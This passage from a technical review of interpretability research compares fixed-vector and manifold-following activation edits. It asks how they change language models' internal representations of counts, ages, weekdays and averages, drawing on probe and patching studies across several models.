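| 1/3 | 48 | 48 | 42 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 2/3 | 54 | 54 | 60 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The two models have identical means, so both edits are perfectly calibrated by that measure. However, Model B never outputs 48 or 54. Its distribution has split into two peaks, at 42 and 60, and the edit changes only how often it gives each answer. The mode reveals this split because it stays at 42 and then jumps to 60, but it doesn't show that the probabilities change steadily.

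We also need the spread, because the mean and mode alone would not distinguish Model A from a model that has both at 48 but gives substantial probability to every number from 35 to 61. In the second model, the edit would have moved the estimate to the right place but also made the model much less certain.

Each birth year the model gave for Popper is a single answer, so it behaves more like the mode of the model's distribution than the mean. The probabilities may have changed smoothly while the most likely year stayed at 1902 and then jumped to 1929. To find out, we would need the full distribution. Llama 3.2 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so Sarfati and colleagues could read the probabilities of all these numbers from one prediction. In Llama 2, a researcher would have to sample many answers or multiply the probabilities of successive digits.

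Averaging over prompts can hide jumps in the same way. Heinzerling and Inui plotted the mean change over 100 people or places for each property. If the model's answer for each person's birth year jumped by 40 years at a different dose, the mean could rise in a straight line even though no single answer changed gradually. Braun notes that steering can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts even when the average effect is positive. Researchers therefore need to report variation between prompts separately from the spread of the model's predictions for a single prompt.

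For a quantity like population, the mean can be misleading even for one prompt. If a model gives 40,000 a probability of 99.9% and 7.5 billion a probability of 0.1%, the mean is about 7.5 million, far from both answers. The median is 40,000, and averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 40,500.

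## What have interventions on counting shown?

Researchers have edited models' internal counts of characters in a line, items in a list, records in a long text and objects in an image. Few of these experiments directly compare adding a fixed vector with moving along the curve, and an edit's success can also depend on the token, the layer and the size of the edit.

### Character counts in Claude

In the "aluminum" prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word would add ten, including its space and full stop, so it would not fit. The unedited model assigns a probability of 0.79 to a line break.

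Gurnee and colleagues swapped in other centroids, which changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the part of the activation in the six main directions was enough, so the model uses the count in those directions. The swap always lands on or near the curve, so the result also fits the view that a position on the curve stands for a count.

The result is weak evidence about whether a fixed vector would have failed, because neither this experiment nor a similar one on characters remaining includes a fixed-direction edit for comparison. The task also tolerates imprecise edits, since the model only chooses whether to break the line. The word fits once the count drops to 40, so any edit that lowers the count by two or more should have the same effect. In the earlier half-circle example, two characters correspond to a turn of 2.4 degrees, over which the curve is practically straight.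 Testing one vector at very different counts, such as 30 and 130, would require text with wide lines.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the count by setting the activation to zero along its six main directions at one early layer. They compared this with zeroing six random directions. Zeroing the count directions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. This suggests that the six directions hold little else that the model needs, so an edit confined to them should have few side effects. The researchers point out that, in general, directions found by PCA can also carry unrelated features.

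Both experiments were repeated for the number of characters remaining in the line, which takes only two directions to represent. Zeroing these directions again mainly hurt the prediction of line breaks, and swapping centroids at the last token of the "aluminum" prompt changed the model's choice. The number of characters remaining is closer to the decision to break the line, since the model has already compared the count with the line width.

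Another experiment changed the text instead of the activation. Some attention heads that help with counting attend to the previous line break, but also to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record code changes. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the prompt without changing the length of the line, and the model stopped reliably predicting the line break. They then inserted 180 different two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction, while a few, mostly related to code, disrupted it badly. The strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The model computed every activation from real text, so a badly constructed activation can't explain the effect. But the researchers didn't report the count the model represented afterwards, so we don't know how much the insertion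 changed it.

### Object counts in images

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, measured how accuracy changes with the strength of the intervention. They showed pictures of one to nine simple shapes to InternVL2-1B, a small model that takes images and text, and asked it how many shapes there were. The four sets of 1,170 pictures differed in whether the shapes and colors varied within a picture. They kept a fifth of each set for testing.

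They first trained a probe to classify the true count from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probe has one weight vector $w_c$ for each count $c$ from 1 to 9. If the true count is $y$ and the model's unedited answer is $\hat y$, the edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{D}}\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert},$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the activation. They tried doses $\alpha$ from 5 to 65. This model's activations have 896 entries, so a dose of 30 adds a vector about as long as the activation itself, and a dose of 65 adds one more than twice as long.

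On pictures with mixed shapes and colors, accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46% at moderate doses. It rose by 6 to 8 percentage points on two other sets. On the fourth set, with one color and mixed shapes, accuracy also rose at first but fell below its starting level at doses of about 45 and above. Random directions of the same length never helped much and did more harm as the dose grew, so the improvement depends on the direction.

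This edit uses a different vector for each of the 72 possible pairs of right answer and model's answer, so the experimenter needs to know both, and it is not a fixed-direction edit in the usual sense. It is closer to a chord edit, but it uses probe weights instead of centroids and can overshoot. Even with the right answer built into the vector, the model was wrong on more than half of the pictures at the best dose. On the same set of pictures, El-Shangiti and colleagues gained about 5 points without supplying the answer, by asking the model to reconsider whenever a separate probe predicted a mistake.

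They say accuracy declines at large doses because the probe's direction is a good approximation only locally. That would fit a curved representation, but a straight one could produce the same rise and fall, because the formula sets the length of the added vector without regard to how wrong the answer was. Suppose the counts lie on a straight line and each step between them needs a dose of 10. A dose of 10 corrects answers that are off by one. A dose of 30 corrects answers that are off by three, but pushes those that were off by one two steps past the target. Accuracy then depends on how many answers are off by each amount, and it falls once the dose is larger than most of the errors require. To tell overshooting from a breakdown of the local approximation, we would need to see which wrong answers the model gave.

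The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers edited pictures the model already got right, where $y = \hat y$ and the formula divides zero by zero. They must have edited some of them, because accuracy fell below its starting level, which couldn't have happened if they had edited only wrong answers.

The probes in this study give better evidence about geometry than the edit does. A probe that predicts the count along a single line did badly, especially in later layers. A probe that predicts it from an angle in a plane and one with separate weights for each count both did well. This suggests the counts don't lie evenly along one line in the later layers, though it doesn't show which layout the model's answer depends on.

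### Items in a list, edited at the last token

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) came closer to testing a fixed direction. They gave six open-weight models a string of identical items, such as a repeated letter separated by commas, and asked how many there were. Each model counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the count with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 in every model at all four depths tested.

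Dai and Fan then edited the activation along the probe's direction, either setting it to the value for another count or adding multiples of the average step per item. They generated about 1,500 answers across the three kinds of edit they tried at this token. Moving along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. The edits were large enough to matter, since in one model an edit meant to change the count by 20 moved the last-layer activation by 57% of the distance between real activations for different counts.

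Replacing the whole last-layer activation with one from a prompt with a different count changed the answer in all 20 trials for each model. Replacing everything except the part along the probe's direction also changed the answer. That part makes up only 3–9% of the squared difference between two counts' activations, so the second replacement is almost the same as the first.

How strongly this result counts against the fixed-direction edit depends on the layer. In the middle layers, Dai and Fan also tried moving the last token's activation along the model's own sequence of activations from one count to the next. This had almost no effect either, so using a straight direction can't be the main reason the fixed-direction edit failed there.

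At the last layer, the shape of the edit did matter. Copying the difference between two activations along a single direction never worked, but copying it along the 8 to 32 directions in which the activations vary most with the count gave 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. However, an edit at that point probably changes what the model is about to write rather than its count. Dai and Fan found that the answer lies in the directions the model uses to choose its output tokens, and that those directions work the same way when the model copies a number from the prompt or looks one up in a list.

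They also tried the rotation described earlier for written numbers. At the last layer of every model, a pair of directions tracks the count with a period of 10, so rotating the activation in that plane should add 1 to 9 to the last digit. The rotation changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 trials per model, and never to the intended digit. Levy and Geva's rotations sometimes worked, but they edited a number written in the prompt, at layer 3. Evidently, a periodic pattern can be readable in a place where the answer doesn't depend on it.

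### A straight path between two answers

Dai and Fan also made a chord edit, moving in a straight line from one count's last-layer activation to another's. They looked at 79 pairs of counts that had a possible answer in between, judging by the first token of the answer. In most pairs, the top answer switched directly from one end to the other about halfway along. A number more than two away from both ends became the top answer in only one pair, and a close neighbor of the starting number became the top answer in six. In four of the six models, no number in between was ever the top answer.

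It's tempting to conclude that the chord left the curve, but at the last layer a simpler explanation is available. Apart from an overall rescaling, the scores for the output tokens depend linearly on this activation. The score of each number $n$ at a fraction $t$ of the way is therefore proportional to

$$(1-t)\,z_a(n) + t\,z_b(n),$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the scores at the two ends. Whether the answer passes through the numbers in between depends on how quickly those scores fall with distance.

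Suppose the ends are 42 and 60, with scores of $-(n-42)^2$ and $-(n-60)^2$ for each number $n$, so the probabilities form bell curves. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight path, the mixed score is highest at $(1-t)\,42 + t\,60$. The model's answer therefore moves steadily from 42 to 60 and is 51 at the halfway point. Now suppose that at each end, the end's own number scores 10, each neighbor scores 6 and everything else scores 0. Halfway along, 42 and 60 both score 5 and 51 scores 0, so the answer jumps from 42 to 60. The models that Dai and Fan tested behave more like the second case. Their result shows that the output scores are sharply peaked, but a chord at an earlier layer, where the model hasn't finished processing the count, could behave differently.

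### Shifting the count at every item

The edits that worked best changed many tokens at once. A linear probe can read how many items the model has seen so far from the activation at each item in the list. Dai and Fan shifted this running count by up to eight in either direction, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the list and continuing to the end. For a shift of 5, for example, the activation at item 20 received the part that normally belongs to item 25, and item 21 received the part for item 26.

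The vector they added therefore changes from item to item, so the edit moves along the model's own sequence of activations. They changed only the part of each activation that lies in a subspace. For comparison, they also tried a shift of the same size along a random direction, and separately applied the original edit at the last token only. The table shows how much the answer changed per item of shift, at the layers where the edit had the most effect. A perfect edit would score 1.

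| Model | Layer | Count shifted at the items | Random direction | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
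| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first three models, shifting the count moved the answer in the same direction, but by less than the full shift. The evidence is clearest at layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b and in gpt-oss-120b, where the comparison edits did almost nothing. At layer 17 of gpt-oss-20b, a random shift had more than half the effect of the real one. The shift barely changed the answers of the other three models. Dai and Fan tested only four layers in each of these, so they may have missed the layers where those models use the running count. In all six models, the shift had little effect on lists longer than the model could count.

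These results support the idea that moving along the curve can change a count. They don't show that a fixed vector would do worse, because the researchers never added a fixed count vector at the items. The shifts were also at most eight items, and the curve may be nearly straight over such a short stretch.

### What a slope below 1 could mean

A slope of 0.43 means that shifting the running count by 8 changes the answer by about 3.4 on average. One explanation is that the model combines the edited count with evidence that the edit didn't change. Items before the point where the edit began still carried their original counts, and the parts of each activation outside the subspace may have carried them too. Giving the edited evidence a weight of 0.43 and the rest a weight of 0.57 would produce this slope.

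Later layers could also rebuild part of the count from the text. Dai and Fan suspect this happens when they edit the earliest layer they tested, a quarter of the way through, where the slope was zero in every model. After a slightly later edit, the remaining layers might undo only part of the change.

As with the birth-year edits, the average may hide differences between prompts. Some prompts had slopes from 0.5 to 0.9, so the average combines strong and weak responses.

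Saturation is another possibility. If the answer followed shifts of 1 and 2 exactly but never changed by more than 2, a straight line fitted to shifts from −8 to 8 would have a slope of about 0.35. Weighted evidence would instead produce a linear response, so a plot for a single prompt could help distinguish the two explanations.

Leaving the curve is a less obvious explanation here than when adding a fixed vector, because the edited part of each activation comes from the model's own activations at another count. However, that part may still combine with the rest of the activation in an unusual way.

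### Counting records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count short records scattered through a long passage. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with passages of about 10,000 tokens, a linear probe at the end of each record predicted how many had appeared so far, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 and 0.83 respectively. But adding the probe's direction at the last record didn't reliably move the answer up or down at any layer. They tested this on ten prompts per model, each with three records, which the model had counted correctly without the edit.

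This may be another failure of the fixed-direction edit, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that an edit at the last record changes only one of several pieces of evidence. When these models answer immediately, attention heads at the answer token attend to most of the records at once. In prompts with two to ten records, the most important heads spread their attention over the equivalent of about 80% of them.

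The representation is also very noisy. Three dimensions capture 98% of the variance among the average activations for one to ten records, but assigning an individual activation to the nearest average gave the right number only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. If the model separates neighboring counts as poorly as this classifier does, even a perfect swap from one average to the next might not change the answer.

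The same models count much better when they first write out the records one by one. Shan and colleagues studied lists without item numbers, so that the model couldn't read its place from the text. They copied the activations at a later item, such as the sixth, onto the item before it. If these activations encode the model's place in the list, the model should skip ahead and write the seventh record next.

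Qwen skipped in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers copied each item's own activations back onto it, Qwen never skipped and Gemma skipped in 2 trials. After skipping, the models nearly always continued with the next record in order, without any further edit.

This shows that the activations control where the model continues, but not that they do so through a number. The activations at the sixth item also contain information about the record itself, such as the name of the city. The model may find that city in the passage and continue from there, without using the number 6. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the copied activations carry both kinds of information. Copying the sixth item's activations from a passage with different cities could separate the two.

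The experiment shows that the right place to edit depends heavily on how the model is working. Once the list was complete, erasing the activations of the original records left Qwen's accuracy at 97% and Gemma's at 70%, while erasing those of the written list lowered it to 1% and 15%. So even a perfect edit to the counts at the original records would have come too late. The experiment doesn't test either the straight edit or the curved one, because it copies whole activations from a real run.

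### Editing the wrong token or layer

When an edit fails, an experimenter can test whether its geometry is the problem by replacing the whole activation, at the same token and layer, with one from a real prompt that has the target count. If the answer doesn't change, a constructed edit there is unlikely to work, whether it adds a fixed direction or moves along the curve. If the answer does change, the location is probably right and the constructed edit is missing something.

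Dai and Fan's transplants show that the right place to intervene can be narrow. They replaced the activations of the last several items in a list with those from a list of a different length, added more items to the end, and asked the model for the total. A model that continued from the transplanted count would answer with the other list's length plus the number of added items. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the activations of the last eight items produced exactly this answer in 10 of 13 new cases. The transplant succeeded in 9 of 20 cases in Gemma 4 26B, where it required twelve items, and in 7 of 18 in gpt-oss-120b. Writing a list's own activations back onto it changed nothing.

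In gpt-oss-20b, transplanting one, two or four items had no effect. Transplanting eight worked if it began at any layer from 2 to 8 and continued upward, but had no effect if it began at layer 9 or later. An experimenter who edited only the last item, or who started at layer 9, would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the count.

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found that individual tokens carry count information that can be extracted and transferred to another context. The number of tokens needed to transfer a count may differ between models and tasks.

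In models that take images, the count may first be spread across the image tokens. *Counting Circuits* (2026) swapped activations between 100 pairs of pictures of black dots. Before layer 15, the image tokens held most of the information that determined the answer, and the correct number became the top prediction only at layers 27 and 28. El-Shangiti and colleagues edited only the last text token. If their model works similarly, an edit at an early layer would compete with information that later arrives from the image tokens.

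Researchers can also test which tokens matter by hiding them. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked attention to the patches that contained some of the black stones in a picture. If these patches drive the count, the answer should fall by one for each hidden stone, and the paper concludes that they do drive it. Hiding a stone would lower the count however the model represents numbers, so this experiment helps to locate the count but does not show the shape of its representation.

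### A count that the answer doesn't use

A model can hold a readable count that never reaches its answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and the 3B model answered 14. In the 1B model, a linear probe nevertheless recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 at every layer. (The lists differed only in length, so the probe may partly have read the length of the prompt.)

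Venkatesh traced each wrong answer to MLPs near the end of the model. In the 3B model, an MLP in layer 26 pushed the answer to 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 items. Replacing its output with an average from lists of different words brought the answers for lists of 8 to 12 items within one of the correct count. In the 1B model, switching off the corresponding MLP never produced the right answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 items, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15 items.

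Venkatesh didn't edit the count itself. If a late MLP writes 14 for several different counts, moving the count from 10 to 12 before that layer would probably leave the answer at 14, however large the edit was and whether it followed a line or a curve. Separating the items with commas corrected the 3B model's answer, so the same edit might change the answer when the prompt has commas.

Other work also suggests that a model can represent one count internally and report another. Dai and Fan mixed the target item with other items so that the count and the length of the list varied independently. In four of the six models, a probe's estimate was within one of the correct count more often than the model's answer was. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models from different training families give different wrong numbers for identical lists, so a cause found in one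 family may not apply to another.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) attributes counting failures to a mismatch between the directions that hold the count and those that the output layer uses to choose digits. Garcia changed the model's weights rather than its activations. Retraining only the output weights for digits raised accuracy to between 61% and 100% on four tasks when the model had to choose a single digit, but left it at 0% when the model wrote its answer freely. A small change to the attention weights raised accuracy in free writing to 83%. Attention moves information between tokens, so writing the correct count freely apparently required this model to carry the count to the answer more effectively, as well as match it better to the output layer.

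## What happens when the two edits are compared directly?

Few of the counting experiments compared a straight edit with an edit along the curve, but two studies by researchers at the AI company Goodfire did. In February 2026, Sarfati and colleagues changed a model's estimate of an average, and in May, Wurgaft and colleagues changed ages, letters, weekdays and months. In both studies, following the curve kept the model closer to its ordinary outputs. How much this counts against adding a fixed vector depends on what the researchers used to construct the straight edit and how they scored the results.

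### Moving an age through Llama

Wurgaft and colleagues edited activations after layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B along the chord and the spline, recording the next-token probabilities at 50 points on each path. They repeated this on 16 prompts with varying correct answers and for up to 50 pairs of values per task. Two ages picked at random from 10 to 100 are about 31 years apart on average, so most of these edits were large.

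Moving along the curve shifted the probability steadily through the values in between, so an edit from 30 to 50 would favor 31, then 32, and so on. The probability jumped between values that are not neighbors when the edit followed the chord, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some chords, unrelated tokens had more probability than any single value. Goodfire's online demonstration includes a chord from Monday to Friday on which the model predicts tokens that aren't weekdays.

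The jumps may have more to do with the layer than with how the model represents numbers. Dai and Fan saw similar jumps at the last layer, where mixing two sharply peaked sets of scores is enough to cause them. Wurgaft and colleagues used layer 28 of 32, choosing a late layer so that the model would have finished working out the answer. A chord there may just mix two nearly finished answers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments change the output directly, and say that the most interesting control would change a quantity the model still has to use, as it uses the character count to place a line break.

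### How natural are the outputs?

To score the two edits, the researchers first described the model's ordinary outputs. For each age, they averaged the model's output probabilities over all the unedited problems with that answer. The average for 40 might put most of the probability on 40 and a little on 39 and 41. An extra category called "other" holds the combined probability of all tokens that aren't ages. They then joined the averages in order of age with a spline to form a second curve, the behavior manifold, which runs through sets of probabilities instead of activations.

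They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, with the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_n \left(\sqrt{p(n)} - \sqrt{q(n)}\right)^2}.$$

The distance between two outputs is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. An output that puts all its probability on 30 is therefore at distance 1 both from one that puts it all on 31 and from one that puts it all on 90. To measure how far apart two ages are, the researchers added up small steps along the behavior manifold.

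Their main score, which they call energy, measures how far the edited outputs are from this manifold. If $p_i$ is the output at the $i$th point of a path, the energy is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{50}\ \min_{q}\left(-\log\sum_n\sqrt{p_i(n)\,q(n)}\right),$$

where $q$ can be any point on the behavior manifold. The sum inside the logarithm is 1 when the edited output exactly matches a natural one, so a perfectly natural path has an energy of 0.

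The units are hard to interpret, so the table also converts each score into a percentage. Suppose the output at one point matches a natural output, except that a fraction $x$ of the probability has moved to outcomes that have zero probability in the natural output. That point adds $-\tfrac12\log(1-x)$ to the energy. The percentage is the value of $x$ that would produce the reported energy if $x$ were the same at all 50 points.

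| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, chord | Equivalent misplaced probability, curve | Equivalent misplaced probability, chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1% | 4% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1% | 4% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 9% | 24% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 19% | 42% |

The chord's energy was about 2.8 times as high as the curve's on average, and the difference was statistically clear in every task. But the outputs along the curve were not fully natural either, especially for ages. One possible reason is that the curve edit, as noted earlier, keeps the part of the activation outside its 64 coordinates, which comes from a prompt with a different answer. The chord edit overwrites that part.

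These averages also combine short edits with long ones. A chord between neighboring ages can hardly leave the curve, while a chord from 36 to 91 can stray much farther from it. An experimenter who wants to add three years would need the energy broken down by the size of the change.

### Do the two curves have the same shape?

Before making any edits, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the representation curve with the behavior manifold by measuring the distance between each pair of values along both. The correlation between these distances was 0.999 for both ages and letters, 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they replaced the distance along the representation curve with the straight-line distance between the two activations, the correlation fell to 0.36 for ages, 0.71 for letters, 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

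The 0.36 means that the straight-line distance between two centroids depends only weakly on the difference in age, so the centroids can't be evenly spaced along a straight line, even approximately.

The 0.999 correlation shows that neighboring ages are evenly spaced in both the activations and the outputs, but not that the two curves bend in the same way. Distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighboring ages. If the steps on each curve are about equal, both distances are roughly proportional to the age difference, so they correlate almost perfectly whatever shape the curves have. Even 91 random points joined in order of age would give a correlation close to 1, because random points in 64 dimensions are all about equally far apart.

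### Working backwards from the outputs

A better test of the match starts from the outputs and searches for activations that produce them. Wurgaft and colleagues call this the pullback. They took a path along the behavior manifold, for example from 36 to 91, and chose evenly spaced target outputs on it. An optimizer then searched for a path through activation space that would produce those outputs. It started from the straight line between the two centroids and could move 10 control points in 32 of the 64 coordinates. The target outputs contained no information about the shape of the representation curve.

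If the model's later layers work properly only near the representation curve, the search should bend away from the straight line toward the curve. The researchers measured how closely the search followed the curve with a version of $R^2$ that is 1 when every point the search finds lies on the curve.

| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
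| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search moved toward the curve in all four tasks, which is evidence that the curve matters to the outputs. The fit is much weaker for ages, perhaps partly because 10 control points are too few to follow a curve that bends through 55 ages. The score is also lenient, because it ignores any movement outside the directions that the representation curve uses. It also compares each point with the nearest place on the curve, even if that place represents the wrong age.

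For ages, letters and months, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the activations at a normal length. Without it, they say, the search could settle on a shortcut that uses unusually long activations. This suggests that some activations far from the curve can also produce natural outputs. If so, following the curve is one good way to get a natural answer, but the later layers don't strictly require it.

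### A car on a hill and a hidden grid

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small network they trained to predict the next frame of a video of a car trying to climb out of a valley. The part of the network that processes each frame produces an activation with 64 entries. A linear probe recovers the car's position from this activation with an $R^2$ of about 0.95, but the average activations for successive positions form a loop. The wall at one end and the goal near the other both look distinctive, and they have similar activations.

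The chord between the wall and the goal is therefore short, although the car would have to cross the whole valley. The straight-line distance between the activations for two positions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the distance along the behavior manifold, while the distance along the representation curve had a correlation of 0.99. Moving the activation along the curve in 20 steps produced predicted frames of the car driving smoothly up the hill. Moving it along the chord produced frames in which the car was blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to its destination.

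The frames are better evidence than the correlation. This network doesn't output probabilities for positions, so the researchers calculated them from the distance between an activation and the average activation for each position. An activation near the average for a position automatically counts as that position, which makes the two curves match almost by definition. The frames don't have this problem because the network generates them itself.

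Another experiment used two coordinates. The researchers assigned ordinary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words, without showing it the grid. The model learned which words were neighbors. Moving along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed the predicted row or column and left the other almost unchanged, while moving along chords again produced jumps. It is useful to be able to change one number without changing another, and energy along a single curve doesn't measure this.

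### Changing the mean without changing the spread

Sarfati and colleagues measured this kind of side effect in the experiment described earlier, where Llama 3.2 1B estimates the mean of a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The lists had a standard deviation of 100, and the edits moved last-layer activations from those for a mean of 300 toward those for a mean of 700.

Both edits brought the predicted mean to 500, so an experimenter who checked only the mean would have judged both successful. But the straight edit made the predictions much more spread out than those for a real list with a mean of 500. When the edit followed a spline through the centroids, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

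It isn't obvious that the straight edit should fail here. At the last layer, a chord essentially mixes the output scores of its two ends. Mixing the scores of two perfect bell curves of equal width gives another bell curve of the same width.

The model's scores must therefore have some other form. They might level off far from the mean. In a perfect bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, a number 200 away from the mean scores 2 points below the most likely number, and a number 400 away scores 8 points below. Suppose instead that no number scores more than 4 points below. Halfway between the scores for means of 300 and 700, each number gets the average of its two scores. That average is $-2$ for 500 (from $-2$ and $-2$), but it is also $-2$ for 300 (from 0 and $-4$) and for 700 (from $-4$ and 0). The model would then be equally likely to write 300, 500 or 700, and its predictions would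 be far too spread out.

The model's predictions can also widen without an edit. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predictions became wider and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. The straight edit may therefore produce a state similar to the model's state when the input contains conflicting evidence. In that case, the edit leaves the curve for lists with a standard deviation of 100 but stays close to a larger surface that also includes wider lists. Comparing the edited activations with those recorded just after the switch would test this.

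The larger surface creates a problem for curve edits too. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one spline for the mean, using lists with a standard deviation of 100, and another for the standard deviation, using lists with a mean of 500. Adding the two changes did not predict the centroids for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. So the right way to change the mean depends on the standard deviation, and a curve fitted to one kind of list may be wrong for another.

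### Following the probes, and a reproduction

The same researchers also tested the two probe-based edits described earlier. Adding a single probe-based direction widened the spread of predictions, as the straight edit between centroids had. Following the curve through the probe vectors kept the standard deviation steady, but only for values from about 300 to 500, half of the intended range.

An independent reproduction on the forum LessWrong, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* (2026), confirmed the main result that the straight edit widens the predictions, while the spline through the centroids mostly preserves their width. The probe-based curve also worked over a substantial range once the size of the edit matched the distance between the centroids.

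Sarfati and colleagues reported that they could closely predict the probe for one mean from the probes for its neighbors, but the agreement was much weaker in the reproduction, even with their released code. This weakens the case for using probes to fill in missing values, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the chord and the spline through the centroids.

### What the straight edit had to work with

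The straight edits in these studies used less information than the curve edits. To reach a mean of 500, the straight edit used only the centroids for 300 and 700, while the spline also used centroids for means between them. With the same information, a straight edit could have gone directly to the centroid for 500 or, without that centroid, to the midpoint between the centroids for 450 and 550. On a circle, the midpoint of a chord a quarter as long is only about a sixteenth as far from the curve, so most of the extra spread might have disappeared.

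The same is true of ages. The midpoint of the chord from 30 to 50 does badly, but an experimenter with all 91 centroids has no reason to use it, because the centroid for 40 is available.

Both paths also end at the same centroid, at least in the 64 coordinates they share, so the experiments mostly compare what happens on the way to the target. Wurgaft and colleagues say they wanted to understand the role of geometry in neural networks and then use this to clarify what steering means. The points in between are the right ones to study for that goal, because that is where the predictions of the two ideas about geometry differ, but they are less relevant to someone who only wants to change 30 to 50.

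Neither study tested the simplest edit, which adds the same vector whatever the starting value. A chord is a more favorable version of the straight edit, so in this respect the published comparisons may overstate how well fixed vectors work. To test the simplest edit, an experimenter could average the steps that add ten years, add that average at every age from 10 to 90, and check whether each answer rises by ten.

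### Natural outputs and correct answers

Energy doesn't measure whether an edit reaches its target. An edit that had no effect would score close to 0 because the outputs would stay natural. An edit meant to produce an age of 40 that instead produced a natural 45 would also score close to 0, because the formula uses the nearest point anywhere on the behavior manifold. Comparing each output with the natural output for the intended age would fix this.

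Oozeer and colleagues reran the four tasks on the Instruct version of the same Llama model, which was trained further to follow instructions. Their chord and curve both changed only the 64 coordinates, which removes the mismatch in the original comparison. Their own learned path replaced the whole activation. The table gives the energy and the probability of the target value at the end of the path. The energies cannot be compared directly with the original ones.

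| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, chord | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, curve | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target probability, chord or curve | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Target probability, learned path | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The curve's advantage almost vanished, and when the numbers were ages, the chord had slightly lower energy. But this is a weak test of the curve because neither edit gave the target much probability. Replacing only 64 coordinates can't fully explain this, since Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced only 64 in their curve edit, and their outputs moved through the values in order. The different version of the model may have contributed.

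The results for ages show that energy can be misleading. The learned path was by far the best at producing the target age, with a probability of 0.79, but it also had by far the highest energy. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the chord and the curve had low energy partly because they mostly failed to change the model's output.

That explanation fits the chord better than the curve. As the edit followed the curve, the model's top answer passed through 95% of the ages between the start and the target, compared with 14% for the learned path. The total change in the output, measured in Hellinger distance, was 8.1 along the curve and 0.54 along the chord. A path that visits about 30 ages in order should be long, and 8.1 works out to a modest change of roughly 0.27 per year of age. Oozeer and colleagues instead interpret the 8.1 as overshooting, because no two outputs can be more than 1 apart.

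### Values missing from the data

A fitted curve would be most useful for reaching values that have no centroid. For quantities that vary continuously, a chain of short chords (straight lines from one centroid to the next) may be enough, because the chain gets closer to a smooth curve as centroids are added. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) divided quantities such as temperature into 5 to 10 ranges, found the centroid of each range in Llama 3.1 8B, and moved along the chords between them.

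Researchers can test how well a spline predicts missing values only if they leave some values out when they fit it. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) did this for weekdays in *MAxBench*. They fitted several shapes to the activations, picked random points from each shape, and moved the model's activation toward those points while it answered unrelated prompts. A second language model judged whether the answers mentioned weekdays, were fluent and followed the prompt. The score, which has a maximum of 2, also rewards covering many different days.

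| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline, all days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
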